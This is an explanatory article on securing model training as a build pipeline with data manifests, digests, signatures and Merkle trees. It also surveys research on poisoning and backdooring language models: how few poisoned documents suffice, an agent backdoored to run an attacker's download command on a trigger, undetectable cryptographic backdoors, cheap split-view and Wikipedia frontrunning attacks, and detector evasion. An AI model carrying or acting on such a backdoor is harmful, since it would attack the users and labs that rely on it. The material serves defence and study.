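# Securing model training as a build pipeline: data manifests, pinned dependencies, isolated runners and signed checkpoints

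## A training run as a build: inputs, outputs and threats

A training run is the computing job that produces a machine-learning model. A program reads a large body of data, adjusts a set of numbers (the model's weights) until they predict that data well, and saves them to a file. This resembles a software build, the process that turns source code into a program that other people can install. Software companies have developed ways, often after an attack, to check what went into a build and whether anybody interfered with it. Securing model training as a build pipeline means applying the same controls to training: an exact list of the data, fixed versions of every library, machines that other jobs cannot reach, and a cryptographic signature on the finished model.

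### What a build is

Suppose a company sells a program for managing office networks. Its programmers write human-readable source code and keep it in a repository that records every change. The program also needs dependencies, which are libraries of code that outsiders wrote and published, and most of these have dependencies of their own. A build server copies the source code, downloads the libraries and runs a compiler, which translates everything into machine instructions. The company puts the resulting file in a registry, from which customers' computers download it. Customers see only this file and have no direct way to tell whether it came from the code that the programmers reviewed.

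SLSA's *Terminology* defines a build as a process that transforms a set of input artifacts into a set of output artifacts, where an artifact is any fixed blob of data. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public specification for recording and protecting how artifacts are produced. Whoever starts the build gives the build platform a few literal values, such as the address of a repository. The platform's control plane, which that person cannot alter, fetches the first dependencies, sets up an environment and starts the steps, which may fetch more files as they run. The definition doesn't require the inputs to be code, so it applies easily to machine learning.

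### One run, from raw text to registry

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), treats the datasets, the training framework and the code that defines the model as the sources and dependencies of a build, and the trained model as the package it produces. A full list of inputs also includes the settings (such as how much the weights change at each step and how much data the program reads at once), any starting weights taken from an existing model, and the random seed, a number from which the program derives its random choices, such as the order in which it reads the data.

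A hypothetical lab wants to train a language model with 7 billion weights. It collects text from the web and from licensed sources. Scripts remove duplicates and junk, then write the remaining 20 TB as 1,000,000 files, called shards, of 20 MB each. An engineer then starts a job on a GPU cluster, specifying one version of the training code, one container image (a packaged set of libraries), a settings file and a random seed.

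The job runs for weeks. It saves a checkpoint every few hours, so a crash loses only a few hours of work. In 16-bit format each weight takes two bytes, so the model's 7 billion weights take up 14 GB. A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger, because it also holds the optimizer state, which is the set of running values that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. When the run ends, evaluators test the last checkpoint and a release engineer copies it into the lab's registry under a name and version number. Other teams fetch it from there to deploy it or train it further.

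Besides the training run, Chaudhuri and colleagues count data cleaning as a build, since the shards it produces differ from the original text. They also count quantization, which converts the finished weights to less precise numbers so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. Each of these steps produces a new artifact that needs its own record.

The run's other output is its logs, which record the error at each step, hardware faults and the settings in force. Most labs collect these with an experiment tracker. The logs are good for debugging but weaker as evidence. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a proposal from Intel Labs for verifiable training pipelines, points out that trackers such as Weights and Biases typically provide only unauthenticated metadata. A reader of such a log cannot prove who wrote an entry or that nobody edited it afterwards.

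### What an attacker could do at each step

Google's *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021) gives a real example of a threat to each link in the software supply chain. Most of these examples have a fairly close counterpart in the invented training run.

| Step in the run | What an attacker could do | Software case of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering raw text | Publish text that the collectors will pick up, in order to change what the model does (data poisoning) | Linux: a researcher sent in deliberately flawed patches |
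| Cleaning and sharding | Mislabel records, weaken a filter, or replace shards in storage | Webmin: an attacker made the build use files that did not match the repository |
| Training code | Slip a change into the repository | PHP: an attacker broke into the project's code server and added two malicious changes |
| Libraries and container image | Publish a malicious version of a package that the run installs | event-stream: an attacker added a harmless dependency, then updated it with malicious code |
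| Starting weights | Offer a doctored model under a familiar-looking name | Browserify: an attacker uploaded a malicious package with a similar name |
| The running job | Change files on the training machines, or copy the job's credentials | SolarWinds: an implant altered the product during each build |
| Saved checkpoints | Swap a checkpoint in storage | Codecov: an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file |
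| Registry | Replace the approved model | Package mirrors: a researcher ran mirrors that could have served malicious packages |

The analogy is weakest in the top row. Human reviewers check Linux patches and caught most of the planted flaws, but hardly anyone reads raw web text before a model is trained on it.

A stolen credential enables several of the threats in the table at once. In the Codecov case, leaked credentials let the attacker write directly to the storage from which users downloaded the program, without touching the build. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* calls this kind of direct upload the easiest attack to carry out. The same page describes the Shai-Hulud worms, which spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, its install script searched the machine for secrets and used any publishing tokens it found to release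 malicious versions of other packages. In the invented run, the job needs one credential to read shards and another to save checkpoints. If the lab instead issues a single credential that can also write to the model registry, one malicious library is enough to replace the approved model.

The attacker can also be someone involved in the training run. Spoczynski and colleagues consider that a provider renting computing to a lab could shorten the training or skip steps to save money, and that a lab could misstate its own inputs.

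SLSA's *Supply chain threats* distinguishes source integrity from build integrity. Source integrity means that every change to the source reflects what the producer intended. Build integrity means that the build used the correct, unmodified inputs and that nobody altered the artifacts between steps. A swapped shard breaks build integrity, but a poisoned web page that the lab's own collectors gathered unknowingly does not, because the lab trained on exactly the bytes it chose. Digests and signatures, the usual tools for proving integrity, protect against the swapped shard but do very little about the poisoned page.

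### Digests, signatures and public keys

A digest is the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, which anyone can run on any file. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is 32 bytes long whether the input is a 20 MB shard or the 14 GB file of weights. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. So if a shard's digest today matches the one the lab recorded last month, the shard has not changed. A match doesn't show who made the file or whether its contents were good. The check is also worthless if an attacker can overwrite the recorded digest along with the shard.

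A digital signature closes that last gap. The signer keeps a secret number, called the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the file's digest with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, but making a valid signature requires the private key. In the invented run, the lab signs the final weights. A server that downloads them recomputes the digest, checks the signature against the lab's public key, and loads the model only if the check passes. An attacker who swaps the file in the registry would also need the private key to pass this check.

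A valid signature shows that someone with the private key, possibly a thief, signed exactly these bytes. The check also depends on having the right public key, since a user who accepts an attacker's key as the lab's will accept the attacker's models too. Sigstore, an open-source system, addresses this by tying signatures to verified identities and recording them in a public log. A signature also doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the file before it was signed.

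### From SolarWinds to model training

The idea that training resembles compiling is older than the security work. In his November 2017 essay "Software 2.0", the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described training as a process that "compiles the dataset into the binary" (quoted in Willison, 2022). He was writing about how programmers would spend their time, which he expected to go into curating data, and it took an attack to prompt people to apply the idea to security.

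SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a network management product called Orion that many US government agencies used. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, intruders entered the company's network as early as January 2019, and the federal government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, describes an implant on the build server that waited for an Orion build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor (here, hidden remote access), and restored the original when the build ended. The intruders left the source code repository alone. SolarWinds then signed the result with a valid signature and sent it out as an ordinary update, as Krebs on Security (2021) recounts.

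SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update and that the intruders later exploited fewer than 100 of them, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

The same attack would work on the invented run. An intruder on the cluster could replace a shard just before the job reads it and restore the original an hour later. Anyone who checked the stored shards the next morning would find every digest correct, and the lab would sign the model without knowing that it was trained on altered data.

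Google released SLSA in June 2021, citing the SolarWinds and Codecov attacks among its reasons. The company based it on Binary Authorization for Borg, an internal system that had controlled what could run on its production machines for more than eight years. The central idea is provenance, a record of how an artifact was produced, including the inputs, build process and platform. SLSA grades builds by how hard that record is to forge. Google later gave the project to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body.

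In October 2023 Google proposed that developers sign models with Sigstore and describe how they were made with SLSA, as they do for other software. It reasoned that training is a build and training data is a dependency. According to Google, a signature assures users that they have the exact model the trainer uploaded, but provenance is needed to address a compromised training process or code repository.

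Google was more optimistic about the remaining work. It wrote that SLSA needed no special extensions for machine learning, but conceded in the same paragraph that better ways to describe datasets and pretrained models were needed. The ready-made build services it recommended suited models that train without GPUs or similar chips, which excludes runs like the 7-billion-weight one. Half a year later, Chaudhuri and colleagues, also at Google, called the higher SLSA levels particularly challenging for models. Signing has moved faster. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a first stable tool for signing models of any format and size.

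### Where the comparison strains

The most obvious difference between training data and source code is size. Two programmers can review a change to source code, and that review is the standard defence against a malicious colleague. At six bytes a word, one 20 MB shard of English text holds about 3.3 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need nine days to finish it, and about 25,000 years to finish all million shards. So people review the scripts and the list of sources but leave most of the text unread. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that tools for tracking dataset versions are immature, and that cleaning or copying often changes a dataset's contents while its version number stays the same.

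Training runs also take longer than ordinary builds. A team that doubts the result of an ordinary build can discard it and start again, but few labs would discard weeks of GPU time. A long run also uses its own output as input when it resumes from a saved checkpoint after a crash, so an attacker who replaces that file changes an input partway through the run. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore prefer to sign every checkpoint, not just the last, for long jobs on shared machines. They also note that many training libraries let engineers feed new data or code into a job that is already running. Such changes can make even a careful record from launch out of date.

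A strong test for tampering in software is to build the same source on two separate machines and compare the digests. Training seldom passes this test even without tampering, because tiny differences in the order of arithmetic on parallel chips grow over the run into different weights. A mismatch between two runs of the 7-billion-weight model would therefore be weak evidence of tampering.

The output of a training run is harder to inspect than the output of a software build. CrowdStrike could decompile a backdoored copy of Orion and compare the result with the code the intruders had injected, which looked much the same. No comparable tool exists for 14 GB of weights. Google's 2023 proposal likened inspecting a model to reverse-engineering a program in search of malware, which suggests that the job is hard but that experts sometimes succeed. According to the 2024 white paper, however, reverse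 engineering is feasible for ordinary software, whereas people can understand a model only in part, by watching how it responds to a small fraction of all possible inputs.

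## Why the finished model does not reveal tampering

The case for securing the training pipeline is that no dependable test of the finished model can show whether anyone tampered with it. This rests on three claims: an attacker needs to change very little of the training data, the effect can outlast later training without showing up in ordinary tests, and examining the weights may not expose it either. The experiments behind these claims use models far smaller than the best commercial ones, and the strongest theorem applies to even simpler networks.

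Most of the tampering discussed here involves a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase.

### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, large models are hard to attack, because even 0.1% of a corpus of trillions of words is billions of words. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest model read 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions, aiming for a model that writes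 normally until it meets a trigger and then produces gibberish. They trained 72 models, including repeats with different random seeds.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Success was measured by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not noticeably weaken the attack. The 250 poisoned documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the larger model's training data.

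In the invented run, that much text would take up roughly 1.7 MB, less than a tenth of one 20 MB shard. Scattered at random, it would touch at most 250 of the 1,000,000 shards. A reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen shards in full would have about a 22% chance of opening at least one that contained poisoned text. At nine days per shard, the reading would take 25 years.

It's less certain that 250 documents would be enough for the invented run. At about four bytes a token, that run uses some 5 trillion tokens, roughly 36 times what a model of its size would get at 20 tokens per weight. Souly and colleagues went no higher than 40 tokens per weight, and only with their two smallest models. However, their results from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples) suggest that clean data dilutes poison slowly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from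 English to German on a trigger. The backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Another assumption is that the poisoned examples are placed at random in the training data. Placement mattered little in pretraining, the long first stage on raw text. When the researchers resumed an open 6.9-billion-weight model from different points in its original run, the backdoor took hold about equally fast. Placement mattered much more in fine-tuning. Poison concentrated at the start mostly wore off during the clean training that followed. Poison at the end worked if there was enough of it, but not if the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) had shrunk almost to zero by then. Spreading the poison evenly worked best for the attacker, and labs that shuffle their data for ordinary reasons spread it this way without intending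 to.

Labs also filter their data, and even an imperfect filter can be useful. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get through must plant 25,000 if the filter catches 99% of them, about 830 if it catches 70%, and 263 if it catches 5%. In *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), the best of the text scanners tested flagged 70% of prompts whose trigger used look-alike characters, but only 4–6% of those whose trigger was an inserted word. The prompts were for a model that handles both text and images, so these rates may not apply to web documents.

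### Whether clean training removes the backdoor

A raw pretrained model that produces gibberish poses little threat, because labs train their models further before release. Hu, Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor through the whole training process (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). They trained Qwen3 models (an open design from the Chinese company Alibaba) with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The goal was an agent that turns requests into commands on the user's computer and, when the trigger appears, issues a malicious command (the payload) to download and run the attacker's program.

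All later training used clean data. The models learned first from examples of good answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could grade. The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear on a victim's machine without the attacker's help.

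For each trigger, they wrote about 1,000 test prompts and ran each one 32 times. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of the 32 answers contained the payload, because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try figure is the share of all answers that contained the payload, which is closer to the risk in any one encounter. The table gives results for the 4-billion-weight model after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

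| Trigger | Payload in at least one of 32 tries | Payload in a single try |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 92.7% of prompts (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| Rare string | 10.5% of prompts (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

The two columns together show that the rare-string backdoor fires unevenly across prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, about 44% of prompts would have produced the payload at least once. Only 10.5% did, so the backdoor must fire repeatedly on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest. A tester who knew the trigger could still miss the backdoor by trying it in the wrong prompts.

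Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. By the end of training, they matched the reference command exactly in 11.5% of test tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the payload in at most 0.06% of answers. Blocking known trigger strings would not help much, since the agent reacted just as often to file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data.

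Souly and colleagues found, by contrast, that more clean pretraining slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor. A short round of simulated alignment, in which they trained the 6.9-billion-weight model to answer German questions in English, nearly removed it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%. I think these results differ from the earlier evidence mostly because the training had a different aim.

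The alignment examples corrected exactly the behaviour that the researchers had planted, whereas the clean training in the Qwen3 experiment taught general skills. A lab that doesn't know what an attacker planted can't target its training this precisely, though broad safety training may still remove some backdoors by chance.

The effect of model size is harder to judge. With the ordinary string, the 32-try figure rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but that is a long extrapolation from three sizes, especially as the three runs at 1.7 billion ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The clean training was also light by commercial standards. The reinforcement learning used 200 tasks and took nine hours on four GPUs.

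Neither experiment shows that a few hundred documents can produce a reliable backdoor that survives to deployment. A poison rate of 0.1% means 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 gibberish documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger drew the payload from only 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, in a single training run. This gap matters most for an outsider who has to publish the poison and hope that a lab collects it. It matters less for an intruder who can write to the lab's storage, because 0.1% of the invented run is only 1,000 shards.

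### What cryptography proves

A search may fail to find a backdoor only because it used the wrong method. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical method would work. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one.

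One of their constructions works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature. If it is, the model gives the answer the company chose. Otherwise, it gives its normal answer. A bank that can only submit inputs and see the answers would have to forge a signature to detect the tampering. The proof relies on the same assumption as most of cryptography, that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A bank that can read the weights might still notice the extra component, because this construction isn't designed to hide it.

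Another construction does hide from someone reading the weights, but it covers only a simple kind of network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π( gᵢ·x + bᵢ ) ) )

The input is x, and h(x) is the decision, either +1 or −1. The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training adjusts only the wᵢ. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution. A dishonest trainer uses a distribution that looks the same but has a secret direction built into it. Adding the secret key to x then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore the decision. Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Even a bank with all the weights and training data could not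 detect the switch.

The dishonest company in this example uses the right data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a perfect record of data and code would therefore not reveal the attack, which is a good reason to protect the random seed as well. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the randomness.

This does not prove that backdoors can be hidden equally well in large language models. Their training adjusts the weights in every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers would survive that. The theorem also assumes that the attacker runs the training. They think poisoned data alone would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical tests can detect its traces.

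*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker can teach a model a secret trigger rule through labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule too. If the attack works, the model can tell triggers from other inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule from the examples, and the defender can run the same procedure. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant in this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, either both sides succeeded or neither did, which is consistent with the theory.

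However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and there may be none before an attack. The proof also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor. Overall, the theory gives more reason to worry about a dishonest training provider or insider than about poisoned web pages.

### How well detectors work

The longest organised effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Starting in 2020, it asked teams to find backdoors in models that the organisers had prepared. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights, is fast and works best on small models, but in large ones the signs of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion,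 which searches for an input that sets the backdoor off, needs far more computing but was arguably more successful. Reese and colleagues call the problem unsolved for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search.

Researchers have found that honestly trained models also learn exploitable shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. A detector may flag one of these shortcuts, so an alarm does not prove tampering. Even if the detector finds a real backdoor, no method is certain to remove it and leave the rest of the model intact.

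Some newer detectors have reported better results. Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) has a suspect model generate text freely, in the hope that it will reproduce memorised poisoned training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner's premise also found little support in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which tested one backdoor and found that only 1 of 512 freely generated texts was related to it.

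A detector that reads only the weights did even better against ordinary backdoors. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that it named part of the trigger in all 14 cases, in models about a twentieth the size of the invented one. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to the method. Traces of the trigger remained in some of those weights, so a better detector might find them, but a better attacker might then hide them too. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. The researchers already knew the triggers, though, so this is more useful for studying a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

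Suppose a lab thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a backdoor. If its scanner catches 36 of every 41 backdoored models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result cuts the chance to about 0.12%. If the attacker knew the scanner and designed the backdoor to evade it completely, the chance stays at 1%. Scanning is an easy way to protect against careless attackers, but a lab can't know in advance whether its attacker will be careless.

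Researchers planted the backdoors in all these experiments themselves. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 for real attacks in which a dormant implant spreads to many AI agents and a later trigger makes them cause coordinated damage. He found incidents that matched individual steps but none that included every step. This doesn't settle the narrower question of whether anyone has backdoored a production model through its training pipeline. A lack of known cases would be weak reassurance, since a well-made backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses it.

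### From the model to the process

The best argument for securing the process is that a lab can detect a changed data shard more easily than a backdoor in a 14 GB file of weights, which it may miss if the backdoor is hidden cleverly enough. If the lab protects its recorded digests and checks the bytes that the job actually reads, it will detect even the subtlest change to a shard since approval, even if the attacker knows exactly how the check works.

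Digests offer little protection against poisoned data that the lab collected itself, and in both large poisoning studies the data was already poisoned when training began.

Another option is to guard the deployed model instead. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence for agents, because nobody can guarantee clean data. Whatever the trigger was, the agent must eventually issue a command, which other software can block or send to a person for approval. Matsuoka similarly points out that a backdoored agent without permission to delete files will not delete any. But these controls work best when the harmful act is easy to recognise. A coding model that sometimes leaves a subtle security flaw, or a loan model that approves the wrong applicant, produces output that looks like normal work.

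Reese and colleagues recommend combining several defences, including careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, and monitoring after deployment. A complete list of training files also helps if a lab learns months later that a website carried poisoned text, because the lab can identify which models were trained on that text and retrain them.

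## Data manifests: fixing what the model was trained on

A data manifest lists every file that a training run reads, with each file's digest, origin and the processing steps that produced it. The lab can check its stored files against the manifest before and during the run. Months later, investigators can use the manifest to find out which models were trained on a particular file.

Labs usually keep other records about their data, but these don't identify its exact contents. A dataset name such as "English Wikipedia" refers to different text every month. People can attach a version tag such as "v2.1" to other files or forget to update it. A dataset card describes what a dataset contains, why somebody made it and its known faults, but two quite different sets of files could fit the same card. A licence record lists the terms on which the lab may use each source. Google's internal catalogue,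 as Chaudhuri and colleagues describe it, keeps a name, an owner, documentation and a unique version identifier for each dataset, alongside a SHA-256 digest, which is the only one of these records certain to change when the data does.

### What goes into a manifest

The manifest for the invented run would have one entry for each shard, plus a few fields for the run as a whole.

| Field | What the lab records | What it is useful for |
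|---|---|---|
| File digest | SHA-256 of the 20 MB shard | Detecting any change to the file |
| Source | Web addresses, or the supplier and contract | Finding all the text from a site that turns out to be malicious |
| Retrieval time | When the lab downloaded each page | Checking whether a page had changed hands by then |
| Filter and tokenizer versions | Digests of the cleaning scripts and of the program that splits text into tokens | Finding shards that went through a faulty filter |
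| Generating model | For synthetic data, the model's digest, its instructions and its settings | Finding data from a model that turns out to be compromised |
| Mixing weights (whole run) | The share of training that comes from each source | Detecting a change in proportions |
| Sampling order (whole run) | The shuffling program and its random seed | Working out what the model had read by each checkpoint |

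The two fields for the whole run cover attacks that leave every file intact. An intruder who edits the mixing weights could make the model train on one source ten times as often, and every file digest would still match. C2PA is an industry coalition that designs "content credentials", which are signed records of where a photo or video came from. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* warns that an attacker can also poison a model by changing how the training data is divided or ordered.

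The C2PA guidance adapts these credentials to datasets. A dataset credential is a list of file addresses and digests. The lab stores it in a separate file because a credential can't be embedded in plain text. Training, test and evaluation data each get their own list, so an auditor can compare the lists and find test files that are also in the training data. One of the guidance's examples uses SHA-1, an older hash function, but a manifest should use SHA-256 or something equally strong because researchers have produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest.

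The digest of a cleaned shard doesn't match anything on the original website, so Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend that the shard's record link back to the original data. They call the history of such changes "lineage."

### One digest for a million shards

The digests of 1,000,000 shards take up 32 MB, and the other fields make the manifest several times larger. A Merkle tree reduces all of this to a single 32-byte digest, and lets anyone check one entry without downloading the rest. The lab builds it as follows:

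1. Hash each manifest entry, including the shard's own digest. This gives 1,000,000 digests, known as leaves.
2. Join the leaves in pairs and hash each pair, which leaves 500,000 digests.
3. Repeat with the new row. If a row has an odd number of digests, the last one moves up unchanged.
4. Stop when only one digest remains. This is the root, and the invented run reaches it after 20 rounds.

Changing one bit of a shard changes its digest, its leaf, every digest on the path above it and finally the root.

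Suppose an auditor has the root from a source she trusts and wants to check that shard 437,201 is in the manifest. The lab sends her the shard, its entry and 20 digests, one partner for each round on the path from that leaf to the root. She hashes the shard and compares the result with the entry. Then she hashes the entry, joins that hash to the first partner and hashes the pair, repeating the last two steps with each remaining partner. If the final hash matches the root, the entry is in the manifest. The 20 digests take up 640 bytes. Twenty rounds are enough because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, slightly more than the number of shards.

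A careful design also puts different prefixes on leaves and pairs before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as an entry. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses Merkle trees to tie sources, processing steps, licences and limits on the use of each source to one manifest. The auditor's check shows that the lab listed the shard, but proving that the run used it takes other methods. She also needs a signature or public log to be sure she has the right root.

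Most of the time spent checking a manifest goes to reading the data. At 1 GB per second, hashing 20 TB takes about 5.6 hours on one stream, or 200 seconds on 100 streams if the storage can keep up. But hashing everything before launch would miss an intruder who swaps a shard for an hour during the run and then restores it, so the job should hash each shard as it reads it. If the run reads the data once over three weeks, it hashes an average of 11 MB per second, about 1% of what a single stream can handle.

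Chaudhuri and colleagues leave open how detailed the record should be. It could range from only a dataset's address to a hash of every example, which would let a lab later tell whether a specific example was in the training data. With an average document of 5 kB, the invented run has about 4 billion documents. Their digests would take up 128 GB, or 0.64% of the size of the data, and a membership proof would grow to only 1,024 bytes. That overhead seems reasonable, especially for a lab that expects requests to delete individual documents.

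### Web pages that change

A digest is useful only if someone computed it before the attacker changed the file. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that exploit the timing of data collection.

In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes a web page after the dataset's publisher has looked at it. Publishers of large image datasets often distribute only a list of web addresses and captions, because sharing the images would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Users download the images later, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the same addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Another dataset, COYO-700M, took nearly a year to collect, and on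 the day it came out an attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases. When they tried to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable for work, they succeeded over 90% of the time. They searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

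Digests stop this attack if the publisher hashes each image when first collecting it and the user's software discards anything that doesn't match. But the publishers of LAION-5B released digests of the web addresses and captions, which stay the same when the image changes. Two older face datasets had digests of the images, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the publishers of six datasets added SHA-256 digests of their images, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool.

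Strict checking also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. Websites often resize or re-encode their images, which changes the digest but does no harm. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more images, but attackers can craft poisoned images whose hashes match the originals.

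If a lab downloads such a dataset without the publisher's digests and then hashes what it received, it will record the attacker's images as correct. The manifest should therefore show who computed each digest and when.

The other attack, frontrunning, works on datasets copied at predictable times. Wikipedia copies its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, and people who train models on Wikipedia generally use these copies. The copying software goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it will reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the copy even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later.

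Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers calculated these figures from edit histories, without editing any articles. Wikipedia would probably ban a real attacker's accounts long before they poisoned that many articles, but the attacker would also need far fewer.

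Digests don't help against frontrunning, because the official copy contains the poison and everyone who downloads it gets the same digest. Delay works better. Moderators take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them. Holding a copy back for a day and then applying the moderators' corrections would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. A lab could also itself use the retrieval times in its manifest and Wikipedia's public edit history to remove text that editors reverted soon after the copy.

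Most of the text in the invented run comes from an ordinary web crawl, where neither defence works well because there is no publisher's hash of a trusted original to check against and no moderator to correct the page later. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if it appears on many different sites, but they leave the details to future work.

### Data that carries its author's traits

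Synthetic data is a different problem because it can affect a model even when the files are unaltered and look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

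Reading the data more carefully may not help, because the signal doesn't have to be in any particular record. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in the training data with a random draw from the numbers the teacher tended to begin its answers with. This preserved the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers but none of its original sequences. In tests of four traits on versions of a small model with 160 million weights, the students still showed 40–92% of the original effect. Testing the student for the teacher's trait can also fail, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes pick up a related trait instead.

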